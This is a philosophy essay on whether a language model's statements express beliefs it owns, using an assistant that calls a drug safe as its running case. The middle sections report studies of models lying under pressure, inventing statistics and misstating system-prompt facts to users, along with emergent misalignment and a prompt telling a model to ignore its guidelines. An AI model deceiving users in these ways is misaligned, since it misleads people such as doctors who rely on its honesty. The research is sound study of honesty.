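Some philosophers would reject all these distinctions because they think a language model's output has no meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge Sita's statement false, even though it would obviously be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment, so her intention helps to determine what her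 words mean. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language, arguing that a string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages and that only a speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. They argue that language models learn from text alone and cannot form such intentions, so their outputs mean nothing. The assistant's reply would be a good example, since "safe", like "tall", needs a standard of comparison, and on this view the model has no intention that could settle which dose or patients "safe" applies to.

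When Hattangadi and Schoubye discuss "tall", they set aside output that piggybacks on a user's prompt. But an assistant is nearly always replying to someone, and a doctor who asks about a particular patient has supplied the standard for "safe". The claim about intentions is also open to doubt. Many leading systems now process images and sound as well as text, and researchers have found internal states that work somewhat like intentions. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, which it then ended with that word. Planning to end a line with "rabbit" is very different from intending to tell someone about rabbits, but it makes it harder to flatly deny that language models have intentions.

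Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that the outputs are literally meaningless but denies that people who converse with chatbots are deluded. He argues that they are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character and its text is a prop. A banana can serve as a dagger in a play whatever its grower intended, and text can likewise serve as speech without a speaker's intention behind it. Such games can teach people about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, a listener who pictures Italy as a boot learns where the town is. Similarly, a doctor could learn something true about a drug from an assertion that the chatbot makes only within the game. Mallory intended the theory for the chatbots of 2023 and allowed that later systems might not fit it.

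Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that Mallory's account leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can defend a statement when challenged, explain its grounds and withdraw it if those grounds turn out to be bad.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post by a writer who goes by TsviBT, makes a different complaint. According to the post, someone who asserts a thing stakes some reputation on it and stays open to questions, and behind generated text there is no thinker who could do either. The post is mostly about people who publish generated text as if they had written it. Against them the argument works even if language models have minds, because the text still isn't the publisher's own testimony. It is less convincing about an assistant that a doctor is questioning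 directly. A commenter replied with the example of a live role-playing game in which the players, speaking in character, jointly solved a logic puzzle about the game's system of magic. The characters had no brains of their own, but real thinking went into what they said. (Whether an assistant can answer for its claims under questioning is a separate matter.)

Williams and Bayne discuss a more demanding objection from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who hold that an asserter must be open to sanction. This means that hearers must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to their tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer is sensitive to its record, but losing credibility isn't bad for it because it has no interests. They see little reason to think that current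 chatbots have interests either.

Williams and Bayne accept much of this and compare chatbots with toddlers. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day only partly understands the practice of assertion and has no real reputation to lose, but she is doing something close to asserting, which they call *proto-assertion*. They think chatbots do it too, with different strengths and weaknesses. They prefer this view to treating the chatbot as a mouthpiece, like a child whose father sends her to the shop to ask for flour. When a general-purpose chatbot answers a question, nobody plays the father's role, because nobody composed or approved the sentence. A manufacturer that wrote "call the drug safe" into a system prompt would come much closer to playing it.

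Whether a language model's statements are called assertions matters less for belief than this debate might imply. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that a sceptic who calls them "quasi-assertions" still needs to argue that people learn from them in a fundamentally different way. Similarly, a toddler who hasn't yet mastered assertion can express a belief about where she has been by saying "zoo!", if she says it at least partly because she takes herself to have been at the zoo. Researchers can investigate whether a language model's sentence has that sort of cause.

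### Comparing what a model says with what it appears to hold

A model that calls a dangerous drug safe because it has bad information is inaccurate but may be honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Their test first elicits what a model appears to believe and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure to lie. It has more than 1,500 examples, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) sorts into six types:

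- denying a widely documented fact when the situation encourages it
- giving the user a false account of facts that the system prompt supplied in private
- standing by a falsehood from earlier in the conversation
- inventing or manipulating statistics
- continuing a draft that contains falsehoods
- producing disinformation on request

Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest. Most leading models of early 2025 scored well on earlier tests of truthfulness but still showed what Ren and colleagues call a substantial propensity to lie under pressure. Adjusting the models' internal activity improved their honesty. Those models are now old, but the system card for Mythos 5.1 shows that the behaviour persists.

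A contradiction on MASK shows that pressure changed the model's answer. Calling it a lie also requires assuming that the answer without pressure was sincere, and that answer is a statement too. The assumption is reasonable for common facts, which a model is unlikely to misstate without pressure, but it is weaker where training has produced a stock reply. In the test types that involve continuing a draft or writing disinformation, a model that completes a false article on request may be doing something harmful, but it is not necessarily lying to the person who asked for it.

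The type with private facts is closest to the drug case. A test of this type might have a system prompt that contains all ten trial reports and encourages the assistant to reassure doctors. The benchmark has no separate questions about belief for this type, on the grounds that the facts are already in the context. But a report can be in the context without affecting what the system takes to be true. In variant 1 the assistant ignores seven of the reports it was given, so such a test could count it as lying when it was only careless.

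Evidence from inside the network could help with such cases. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. Similarly, an assistant playing a sales representative might call the drug safe while its activations still represented the claim as false. The same researchers found broader changes after *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, gives a model a generally malicious character. However, Lampinen and colleagues found that an internal direction for whether a claim is true can vary with the character the model is playing. A reading of that direction may therefore show what one character accepts rather than what the model accepts in every role.

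### What Šekrst found about self-descriptions

Šekrst traced models' statements about their own minds back through training rather than looking for contradictions. She studied Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, a text collection from before chatbot transcripts were common, and OLMo 2, whose pretraining text includes such transcripts. She tested a Pythia model at 34 checkpoints (saved stages of training) and an OLMo 2 model at 32, and tested OLMo 2 again after each of three stages of post-training. She collected about 90,000 continuations from 40 test items. She also counted phrases in four bodies of text: the Pile, a web collection called Dolma that stood in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, the example dialogues from post-training, and the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

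OLMo 2 learned the stock denial of having feelings from the example dialogues it was trained on after pretraining, not from newer web text, as Šekrst had expected. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, the newer web text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues. At the end of pretraining, the model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". After training on the dialogues, that probability was about 0.25.

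Šekrst sets two requirements for a self-report. The *reference condition* is that the word "I" refers to the system that produces the report, and the *causation condition* is that the reported state helps cause the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the causation condition, because today's weather does not affect what the loudspeaker plays.

Before post-training, the models' use of "I" did not reliably refer to the models themselves. Even when the OLMo 2 base model wrote in the first person as an AI, it was continuing a story about a chatbot 74% of the time. After post-training, the assistant spoke as an AI, but what it said depended heavily on the prompt. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but said it was conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. In 24 of the 25 diary entries it wrote "as itself", it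 described a human day, with details such as birdsong or a jog in the park. Removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak cut the share of continuations with first-person references to being an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%.

Šekrst also explains why the training could not have made the reports reliable. The people who compared answers saw only the finished text, not any inner state. Training would have produced the denial of consciousness just as often if it were false. The same is true of a trained claim to be conscious, so neither is evidence about the system's inner life. Šekrst grants that someone can still doubt machine consciousness on other grounds, but they can no longer cite the assistant's denial as support. She concludes that nobody has shown that these systems meet the causation condition, but not that they cannot meet it. In one experiment she cites, Jack Lindsey inserted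 representations of known concepts into Claude models' activity, and in the best conditions the models' self-reports reflected them about 20% of the time.

Her models had only 410 million to 1.4 billion weights, and developers have put much more work into the character of a commercial assistant. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to treat its consciousness as an open question. A large assistant might therefore answer more consistently than OLMo 2 did, but if that consistency came from the same sort of training, it would not make the answers better evidence.

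The sentence "the drug is safe for the heart" is very different from a self-description. It contains no "I", so the reference condition requires little more than that "the drug" refers to a drug. The causation condition splits into two. The sentence is evidence about the drug if the drug's effects helped cause the system to produce it, and it expresses a belief if the system's taking the drug to be safe helped cause it.

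Claims about the world are much better evidence about their subject. Patients took the drug, researchers wrote up the trials, and the reports reached the assistant through its training text or its context. A rater with enough time and knowledge can also check the claim. Training text is a source of information about the drug, so tracing a sentence about the drug back to that text doesn't discredit it the way it discredits the stock denial of consciousness. In variant 2 the information was badly incomplete, but it still came from three real trials.

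Researchers could test whether the sentence expresses a belief in the way Šekrst did. They could tell the assistant, without giving evidence, that everyone knows the drug is dangerous, and then ask about its safety. If the answer simply follows the prompt, it shows compliance more than belief. Šekrst would also accept a test in which changing an internal state changed the report, provided that researchers had identified the state without relying on the reports in question. Mendozza and Søgaard's probes come close to this for factual claims, because they were trained on settled facts. By contrast, some studies of machine consciousness derived their internal directions from the models' own affirmations and denials. An assistant's claim about a drug could therefore pass such tests, even though its claims about itself have so far failed them.

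### Which entity is the believer

Suppose two hospitals run assistants on the same model. The first hospital's software gives its assistant the three favourable reports, and the assistant says the drug is safe for the heart. The second hospital's software gives its assistant the other seven, and that assistant says at the same moment that the drug damages the heart. Both assistants may be sincere by every test above, which raises the question of which entity holds each belief.

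If the bearer is the trained model, it believes both claims about the drug at once. David Chalmers rejects this answer for other reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin set out. A model in this sense is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. Congdon (2025) observes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that the weights are just numbers and compute nothing until hardware runs them. Someone who takes the model to be the bearer could say that it believes neither claim and merely tends to follow whatever documents it receives. That seems right for the two hospitals but wrong for variant 2, in which the claim comes from the weights and may turn up in thousands of conversations that contain no reports. In that case, it helps that the model stays fixed.

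The hardware is no better a candidate for holding the belief, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can serve both hospitals at once.

Chalmers attributes beliefs to the *thread*. The abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the things we talk to as virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads. A post titled *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares such an entity to an online shopping cart, which people accept as real even though many computers around the world keep it going. Chalmers wants the holder of a belief to be what handles the conversation, to last throughout it, to be a single system, and to have coherent beliefs and desires that match those it appears to have. The two hospitals are consistent with his view because there are two threads, each with one consistent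 belief. A drawback is that the view implies a vast number of short-lived believers, each of which separately believes that Paris is in France.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript lasts through a conversation, and that the lasting partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network passes on far more than text, because it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them in later steps. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions. Links of this kind carry the plan to end a line with "rabbit". Keeling and Street (2026) answer Birch differently in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, placing the character in the exchange between user and machine rather than inside any one network. They argue that the character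 may be real because we can predict the conversation far more efficiently by crediting it with beliefs than by describing the computation. If they are right, several models could sustain the same believer in turn.

Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about that case. When a service switches models mid-conversation, the new model cannot use the old one's stored results and has to process the transcript afresh. They conclude that a new believer takes over, and they favour attributing beliefs to the *virtual instance*, which is one model running one conversation. Suppose the assistant in variant 2 called the drug safe, and the service then switched to a model whose training text had included all ten trials. The new model might answer that the drug damages the heart. On Chalmers's view, a single believer has changed its mind, although no new evidence appeared in the conversation. It seems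 more natural to say, with Beckmann and Butlin, that one believer has replaced another that was trained on different text. At the first hospital a switch would matter less, because the three reports are in the transcript and the new model would probably reach the same conclusion from them.

Marks and colleagues prefer to attribute beliefs to the assistant persona. But if one persona speaks in every conversation, the two hospitals produce the same contradiction as before. A character who said opposite things in two chapters of a novel would be inconsistent or lying, and the assistant is doing neither at the two hospitals. Beckmann and Butlin avoid this problem with a version in which the believer is one persona within one conversation. This version also helps when the persona changes during a conversation. In a small experiment of theirs, a conversation had led the model Qwen 3 32B to speak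 as a conscious entity, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times it was asked who it was. After they edited the stored results from its earlier turns, it called itself a language model all ten times. If the assistant called the drug dangerous and later, as a quite different character, called it safe, there would be a case for counting two believers. But the later character would still have access to everything the earlier one had worked out, which favours counting one. Beckmann and Butlin leave the question open and allow that there may be no single correct way to count.

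Asking the system which of these things it is would not help. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that trained models to understand "I" as referring to different things, including the weights, the single instance and the whole model family. The system's answer would reflect a choice somebody made in training, much like OLMo 2's denials.

The remaining candidate is the deployed system, which includes the operator's instructions, the document database and any search tool. Each hospital has its own system, so again there is no contradiction. If the first hospital's database supplies the same three reports every time, its assistant will call the drug safe next week as well, and the staff may reasonably speak of what "the hospital's assistant" thinks. The thread does not fit this way of speaking. But if the software retrieved different reports for two doctors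 on the same ward, one deployed system would give opposite answers, and the contradiction would return.

It therefore seems best to choose the believer according to where the claim came from. When the claim rests on documents in one conversation, the believer is the thread or the virtual instance, which differ only if the service switches models. When the claim comes from the weights and recurs across conversations, the believer is the model speaking as the Assistant. The deployed system is a reasonable choice when a permanent database keeps producing the same answer. In variant 4, the choice affects what the believer could have known. The seven unfavourable reports are not in the thread, but a deployed system that includes web search could have found them with one query.

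## Minimal attributability of a belief

Even when we know which entity has a belief-like state, that state may not be the entity's own in the sense that matters when we assess the entity. For example, a woman who has checked the front door four times may be unable to stop thinking that it is unlocked, yet reasonably say that she doesn't believe it. Philosophers developed this sense of ownership mainly for human actions, in debates about moral responsibility, and parts of it may not suit an AI system.

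### Watson, Shoemaker and Smith

Watson drew his contrast between attributability and accountability in 1996, in reply to Susan Wolf. Wolf was criticising "real self" theories, on which people are responsible for what they do if it comes from their own values. One of her examples is JoJo, whom an evil dictator raised to be a sadistic tyrant. JoJo is perfectly happy with his desires, and his cruelty comes from his values, but his upbringing left him unable to see anything wrong with it. Wolf thought that blaming him might be unfair and that real self theories capture only a superficial kind of responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson agreed that responsibility involves more than attributing actions to people. But he denied that attribution is superficial, because what people do out of their values shows where they stand on things that matter. Holding people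 accountable involves demands and sanctions, which have to be fair, and fairness may require that the person had some control. On Watson's view, the cruelty is JoJo's own even if it is unfair to blame him for it.

Many later writers treated Watson's two kinds of responsibility as competing theories of one thing. Luvisotto traces this reading to Neil Levy. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* summarises Watson accurately, but then sets "attributionists" against "volitionists", who hold that people are responsible only for what they have directly or indirectly chosen.

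David Shoemaker added a third kind. His *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argues that a complete theory must explain all three. Matthew Talbert's 2016 review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains how each kind concerns something we care about in other people. Attributability concerns their character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns their judgment, and requires that they could weigh the reasons for and against doing something. Accountability concerns their regard for others, and the fitting responses are anger and gratitude. Shoemaker's main evidence comes from people who seem open to some of these responses but not others. A psychopath, for instance, may deserve disdain for his cruelty even though he can hardly see other people's interests as reasons. Talbert is not sure the responses separate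 neatly, since when most of us call someone cruel, we also disapprove of the judgments that person tends to make.

Angela Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, thinks answerability is the only kind of responsibility. In her view, people are responsible for something if it makes sense, at least in principle, to ask them to justify it. It makes no sense to ask people to justify their height, for example. Shoemaker had proposed that some deep attachments, such as a mother's care for a son who has become a serial killer, are attributable to us even though we hold them for no reason. Smith suspects that the mother does have reasons, in the history she shares with her son, because a woman who gave him up at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel that care. She concedes that such examples cannot settle the matter.

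Smith's better argument uses obsessive-compulsive disorder, which explains much of what a sufferer does. On Shoemaker's definition, the disorder should therefore be attributable to the sufferer, but we don't hold people responsible for it. If we call Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital and then learn that he has a severe form of the disorder, we take the word back. Smith concludes that we apply words like "coward" only to people we regard as answerable, and that attributability without answerability is not a form of responsibility.

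Both sides accept that some attitudes belong to a person in a way that height and compulsions do not. They disagree over whether belonging in this way is itself a kind of responsibility. Minimal attributability requires only that an attitude belong to the person in this way, though Smith could fairly ask how anyone would tell which attitudes do without asking which ones the person can be called on to justify.

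### What makes a belief one's own

Luvisotto follows Watson closely, holding that people are responsible in the attributability sense for "what manifests something of their evaluative orientation, insofar as it does". This is hard to apply to beliefs because the orientation depends on a person's values. We choose actions because we see some value in them, but we base beliefs on evidence, which does not depend on what we value.

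Luvisotto begins her answer with the Marquis de Norpois, a diplomat in Proust, who believes it would be unseemly to ask the Comte de Paris a certain question. The narrator's parents find him trite but well bred. They are judging him for his belief, since he would be just as trite if he asked the question anyway. He need not have broken any rule of good thinking, because he may have excellent evidence that the Comte would mind. Luvisotto thinks such cases are common. Two people can read the same election programme, and one concludes that the candidate would make a great president while the other expects a dreadful one. Both may be rational, because they weigh the evidence by different standards, and each conclusion shows something about the person who reached it.

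However, this is too narrow as a general test of ownership. Luvisotto's doctoral thesis, *An aretaic account of responsibility for beliefs* (2021), includes the example of someone who believes that Auckland is the capital of New Zealand. She calls the belief "quite irrelevant" to how we would assess the person, beyond showing a gap in their knowledge of geography. Yet it is plainly that person's own belief. An assistant's belief about a drug might be similarly irrelevant to how we would assess the assistant, or it might reveal something about what the assistant treats as a good reason, for example if the assistant gave more weight to the manufacturer's praise than to seven trials. The belief could be the assistant's own in either case.

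Ownership is central to the account by Osborne, in *Doxastic Responsibility, Guidance Control, and Ownership of Belief* ("doxastic" means having to do with belief). A person has *weak doxastic ownership* of a belief just in case two things are true:

- She holds it for reasons that she takes herself to have, or is disposed to take herself to have.
- It reflects an evaluative judgment that she regards as her own, or is disposed to, meaning that on reflection she would endorse it as expressing her values.

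The second condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the judgment is often just that the evidence supports the belief.

Osborne calls this ownership weak by contrast with Miriam McCormick's version, which also requires that people have come, over time, to take responsibility for the process that produces their beliefs. Osborne offers several counterexamples. In one, Jane is losing her beliefs to a brain disease, and each night her brother's computer program secretly replaces the lost ones with exact copies. Eventually all her beliefs come from a process she never took responsibility for, but she still endorses them and they still reflect her judgments. In another, Swampman forms by chance out of the sludge of a swamp, fully able to reason and talk, and announces that the people watching are his inferiors and should serve him. Osborne allows that intuitions about Swampman may be unclear.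 Still, his lack of a childhood seems a minor worry compared with whether he understands what he is saying. The same could be said of an AI system, which never grew up among people who blamed and praised it.

Osborne also distinguishes two ways for a belief to be attributable to a person. It is *descriptively* attributable if it is somewhere in her psychology, and *normatively* attributable if she has weak ownership of it. Normative attributability makes her answerable, because Osborne thinks anyone who owns a belief is open to the question "why do you think so?". Minimal attributability falls between the two. It requires more than the presence of a state somewhere in the system, but does not require the system to regard any reasons or values as its own.

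### Three conditions for an AI system

These accounts, together with the earlier tests for belief and sincerity, suggest a candidate set of conditions. A statement expresses a belief that is an AI system's own if:

1. the system has a belief-like state that works across contexts, so that it shapes answers to many different questions and not just to one form of words;
2. the statement issues from that state;
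3. the state fits with the system's other standing attitudes, in that it combines with them to produce conclusions and advice, and the system does not disown it when the matter comes up.

The first condition excludes answers that merely follow the prompt. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers a model that reports that some code can be exploited and then, when asked about its evidence, replies that its analysis does not justify that conclusion. The model appears to believe something against its own better judgment, but it may only be responding to two different prompts. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that answer different users inconsistently. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers one way to investigate this, by checking whether a model's outputs fit a single underlying belief state that would let an observer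 predict them. Its results support attributing beliefs to models as a useful abstraction. However, they cover only one-off decision problems, and a sceptic could accept them and still deny that the models believe anything.

The required range of contexts depends on the believer. For a belief that comes from the weights, the range includes many separate conversations. A belief that rests on documents in a single conversation can only appear there, so it must shape the answers to different questions within that conversation.

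The second condition is the causal one that Šekrst applied to self-reports, and researchers can test it in the same way.

A belief can fit with someone's other attitudes, as the third condition requires, without being consistent with them. Smith describes a man who fears spiders and sincerely says that they are not dangerous. His attitudes conflict, but both are his, which is why we can call him irrational. The condition excludes a state that is cut off from the rest, such as the thought about the front door. For an assistant, the other standing attitudes would include general beliefs, such as that heart damage is serious, and whatever in it works like an aim of helping the doctor. Asking the assistant to reflect is a weak test of fit, and looking at the advice it gives is a better one. Freedman and Toni cite their earlier work, in which models could not report their confidence in a claim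 in a way that obeyed the basic axioms of probability.

None of the three conditions requires access to counterevidence. Suppose somebody locks away every document that counts against a belief. The believer's state still shapes the same answers, causes the same statement and combines with the same attitudes, so the belief is as much the believer's own as before. Osborne makes a similar point with Kate, whose belief that extraterrestrials have visited Earth is her own even though she has no idea what evidence might change her mind. Helton may be right that a state counts as a belief only if its holder is able to revise it, but a believer can have that ability without having access to any counterevidence.

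### A thermometer, a parrot and three people

The conditions should give sensible results for familiar cases before anyone relies on them for unfamiliar ones. In every case below except the first, the statement is that a certain drug is safe.

| Case | State works across contexts | Statement issues from it | State fits other attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermometer shows 20 °C | no | yes | no |
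| A parrot repeats the sentence | no | no | no |
| An actor speaks the line on stage and happens to believe it | yes | no | yes |
| A hypnotist induced the belief in someone | perhaps | yes | usually not |
| Someone grew up in an isolated community that hides the unfavourable trials | yes | yes | yes |

The thermometer's reading depends on an inner state that carries information about the room, so the second condition alone would make the thermometer a believer. But that state only moves the display. The parrot, unlike the thermometer, probably has some beliefs, for instance about where its food is, but it has none about the drug. The conditions apply to one belief at a time, so a system may meet them for some of its statements and not for others.

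The actor has the belief and the right accompanying attitudes, but his line doesn't express them, because he would have spoken it whatever he thought. An audience member who later discovered his real opinion could attribute the belief to him, but not on the basis of his performance.

Hypnosis is the least clear case. Real self theorists say that people under hypnosis are not governing what they do by their own values, and Osborne expects that a belief from posthypnotic suggestion or brainwashing will usually be unconnected to a person's judgments and dispositions. If so, it fails the third condition. However, that is a point about how such beliefs tend to behave, not about where they come from. Suppose the belief settled in, and a year later the person was giving reasons for it and planning around it. Osborne's verdict on Jane, whose beliefs all come from a computer program, suggests that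 it would by then be the person's own. (Developers can train beliefs into language models deliberately, which raises the same problem in a more practical form.)

The last case resembles one in Daniel Buckley's *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility* (2025). Doug lives in a community whose leaders have shut out all outside evidence about climate change. He wants to know the truth and often looks into it at the library, but everything available to him suggests that humans are not changing the climate, so he believes that. Buckley finds it clear that the belief is Doug's. It is not like an itch or a compulsion, and Doug did not form it in an altered state. The belief also meets the candidate conditions, as would the belief of someone who had never heard of the seven unfavourable drug trials.

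### Objections

One worry is that the conditions are far too easy to meet. A program could consist of nothing but an enormous table that pairs every possible conversation with a reply some sensible person wrote in advance. It would produce replies that call the drug safe, recommend it to patients with weak hearts and defend the recommendation when challenged. The program would then count as owning the belief that the drug is safe, and owning a belief in this sense would mean very little.

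The table fails because the conditions concern what produces the replies, and its replies come from separate entries that happen to agree, not from one state that works across contexts. Anyone could rewrite the entry about safety without changing the one about weak hearts. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering experiments suggest that language models, by contrast, can have such a state. Real networks may still be table-like in places, as the one-off rules in Othello-GPT suggest, so it is safer to run the test for the belief in question.

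Schwitzgebel could not give this reply, because he thinks the mechanism behind a pattern of behaviour doesn't matter. He would presumably have to attribute belief\*, or something close to it, to the table. This is a smaller problem for his view than it seems, because nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any table that could exist would fail after a few unexpected questions.

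Smith and Levy would object that attributability is not really responsibility. Levy complains that it amounts to grading people, as one might grade a car as defective. Luvisotto replies that grading does not hurt in the way that judgments of attributability do. It is an injustice to wrongly call someone lazy, but not to wrongly think their star sign is Gemini. She also thinks Smith's example of obsessive-compulsive disorder does not undermine her view, because compulsive beliefs show nothing about what a person values or sees as a good reason.

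These are good replies for people, but they are much less help with an AI system. On Luvisotto's own account, the responses in question "occur only between fellow human beings", and it is doubtful that an assistant suffers any injustice when a doctor wrongly calls it gullible. It seems better to concede that if responsibility requires more than ownership, minimal attributability is not a kind of responsibility. Its definition does not make it one. It identifies whose belief is under discussion, which we need to know before we can ask whether that believer should have known better.

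In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) compare a taxi driver, Travis, with a self-driving taxi, Tesber. Each wants only to maximise profit, finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night, works out that nobody is watching and runs him over to save time. They argue that if Travis is blameworthy because he doesn't care about doing right, then so is Tesber. They explain caring in terms of desires, and on one theory they draw on, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, which a machine can certainly have. Even if they are right about Tesber, their argument does not extend to simple false belief, because it applies only when conduct comes from a desire for something bad or the lack of a desire for something good. An assistant that calls a drug safe because it never received the seven unfavourable reports might care about patients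 as much as it should.

Luvisotto also argues that attributability does not reduce to accountability, although criticising a belief can look like pointing out that the believer has broken a norm. To call someone dogmatic, for example, may just be to say that they failed to revise a belief when they should have. Luvisotto accepts that dogmatists often do break norms and that others can hold them accountable for it, but Norpois breaks none. She also observes that we react quite differently to an anti-vaxxer, an orthodox Christian and a hippie, even if all three are dogmatic, because it also matters what each takes to be a good reason.

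The answer is simpler for minimal attributability, because most beliefs we attribute to people are true and well supported, and we attribute them without criticising anyone. A collapse into answerability is the more serious threat, because both Smith and Osborne tie owning a belief to being open to a demand for reasons. Small children are a difficulty for them. A two-year-old who believes there are biscuits in the cupboard will drag a chair over to it and protest if someone moves the tin. It would be odd to say that the belief isn't hers, though nobody can expect her to justify it. Osborne could reply that the child's belief is only descriptively attributable. But that would put it in the same class as a belief left behind by hypnosis that is unconnected to the rest of a person's thinking, and the child's belief is connected to nearly everything she is doing.

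Buckley objects from the opposite direction. Many writers on epistemic blame think we can hold people accountable for a belief only if it reveals a flaw in them as thinkers, such as laziness or bias. Buckley contrasts Doug, whose belief reveals no such flaw, with Sam, who has plenty of evidence for human-induced climate change at hand and would feel compelled to change his mind if he considered it carefully, but doesn't bother. Buckley argues that outsiders can still hold Doug accountable without blaming him, by no longer taking his word about the climate. He borrows a comparison from Antti Kauppinen. A driver whose reliable friend assured him that his drinks were weak may not deserve resentment when the police stop him, but he should still pay the fine.

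Ownership still matters on this view, because Buckley drops only the requirement of a flaw in the believer's character. He keeps basic attributability, and begins his argument about Doug by establishing that the belief is Doug's own. The candidate conditions do not mention flaws either, so they are compatible with his view.

Buckley's argument challenges the separation between owning a belief and being accountable for it, because it allows Doug to be accountable for a belief whose counterevidence he could not get. The argument depends largely on whether distrusting Doug about the climate holds him accountable, since it could be no different from ceasing to consult an out-of-date encyclopedia. Buckley answers that we treat clocks, thermometers and people talking in their sleep that way, but that Doug is fully rational and still exchanges information with others. Kauppinen seems to side with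 the critics. He thinks we should not lower our trust in someone whose famous logic professor has misled them into one bad inference, because the mistake does not come from their own habits of thought. We would naturally distrust Doug's claims about the climate either way, so that distrust alone does not settle whether Buckley or Kauppinen is right. Buckley's argument applies to an AI system only if the system is more like Doug than like a thermometer, and meeting the three conditions does not establish that.

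### The conditions in the drug case

The assistant has the most evidence in variant 1, but the belief is also hardest to attribute there. Whether we can attribute it depends largely on why the assistant ignored seven of its ten reports. If those seven simply had little effect on it, the assistant may have formed a belief from the other three, and that belief could meet all the conditions. If the system prompt praised the drug and the assistant was only going along with it, the reply fails the second condition, as the actor's line does. If the assistant could list the seven findings correctly and still called the drug safe, it might simply be irrational, like the man who fears spiders. But if it called the drug safe only in reply to one direct question, while its advice to patients followed the seven reports, there would be no belief in the drug's safety to attribute.

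In variant 2, the candidate believer is the model speaking as the Assistant. The first condition is the most likely to fail, because the model may be inconsistent about such an obscure drug. If the model makes the claim consistently and gives advice that matches it, the belief is its own, whether the other seven reports were behind a sign-in page or someone removed them on purpose.

In variant 3, the belief would belong to the thread or virtual instance. The main doubt is whether the assistant believes anything about the drug or is only summarising what the operator supplied, since "The drug is safe for the heart" can be short for "these reports found it safe". The doctor could find out by asking something the reports do not cover, such as whether a patient who has already had a heart attack should take the drug. An assistant that reasons from the drug's safety to an answer is using the claim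 as its own, whereas one that goes back to describing the three trials may not be.

Variant 4 gets the same result. The assistant could have searched the web and did not, but an unused search tool doesn't change the state that produced the reply or how that state fits with the rest. Being easy to correct doesn't make the belief any more or less the assistant's own.

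## What fuller epistemic responsibility requires

A belief can be someone's own even if it would be unfair to blame them for it. What blame requires is easier to see with people than with machines, so suppose a human doctor has all ten trial reports and tells a patient that the drug is safe for the heart. If the patient later learned that seven of the trials were unfavourable, he would probably hold the belief against her. A well-known argument implies that he would be wrong to blame her, however badly she had read the reports, because nobody is responsible for any belief.

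### The argument from control

The argument has two premises: people are responsible only for what they control voluntarily, and they do not control their beliefs voluntarily. Its best-known source is a 1988 paper by William Alston, whose target was slightly narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), he wanted to show that having a justified belief is not a matter of meeting one's obligations, since nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do. He asks readers to imagine being offered $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony, and to try to believe it. He doubts that anyone could.

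Alston distinguished four kinds of control. We can do some things, such as picturing a pink elephant, simply by deciding to. Switching on a light takes a single act but also depends on conditions outside our control, and learning an instrument takes months of effort. In other cases, we can make a result more likely but can't count on it. Alston thought we have at most this last kind of control over our beliefs, and that it is too weak to support talk of obligation and blame. The doctor can reread the reports, but she can't choose in advance what she will conclude.

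Osborne, in *A Two-Dimensional Account of Responsibility for Belief*, presents the problem as three plausible claims that cannot all be true: we sometimes rightly hold people responsible for their beliefs, responsibility for something requires voluntary control over it, and we have no voluntary control over our beliefs.

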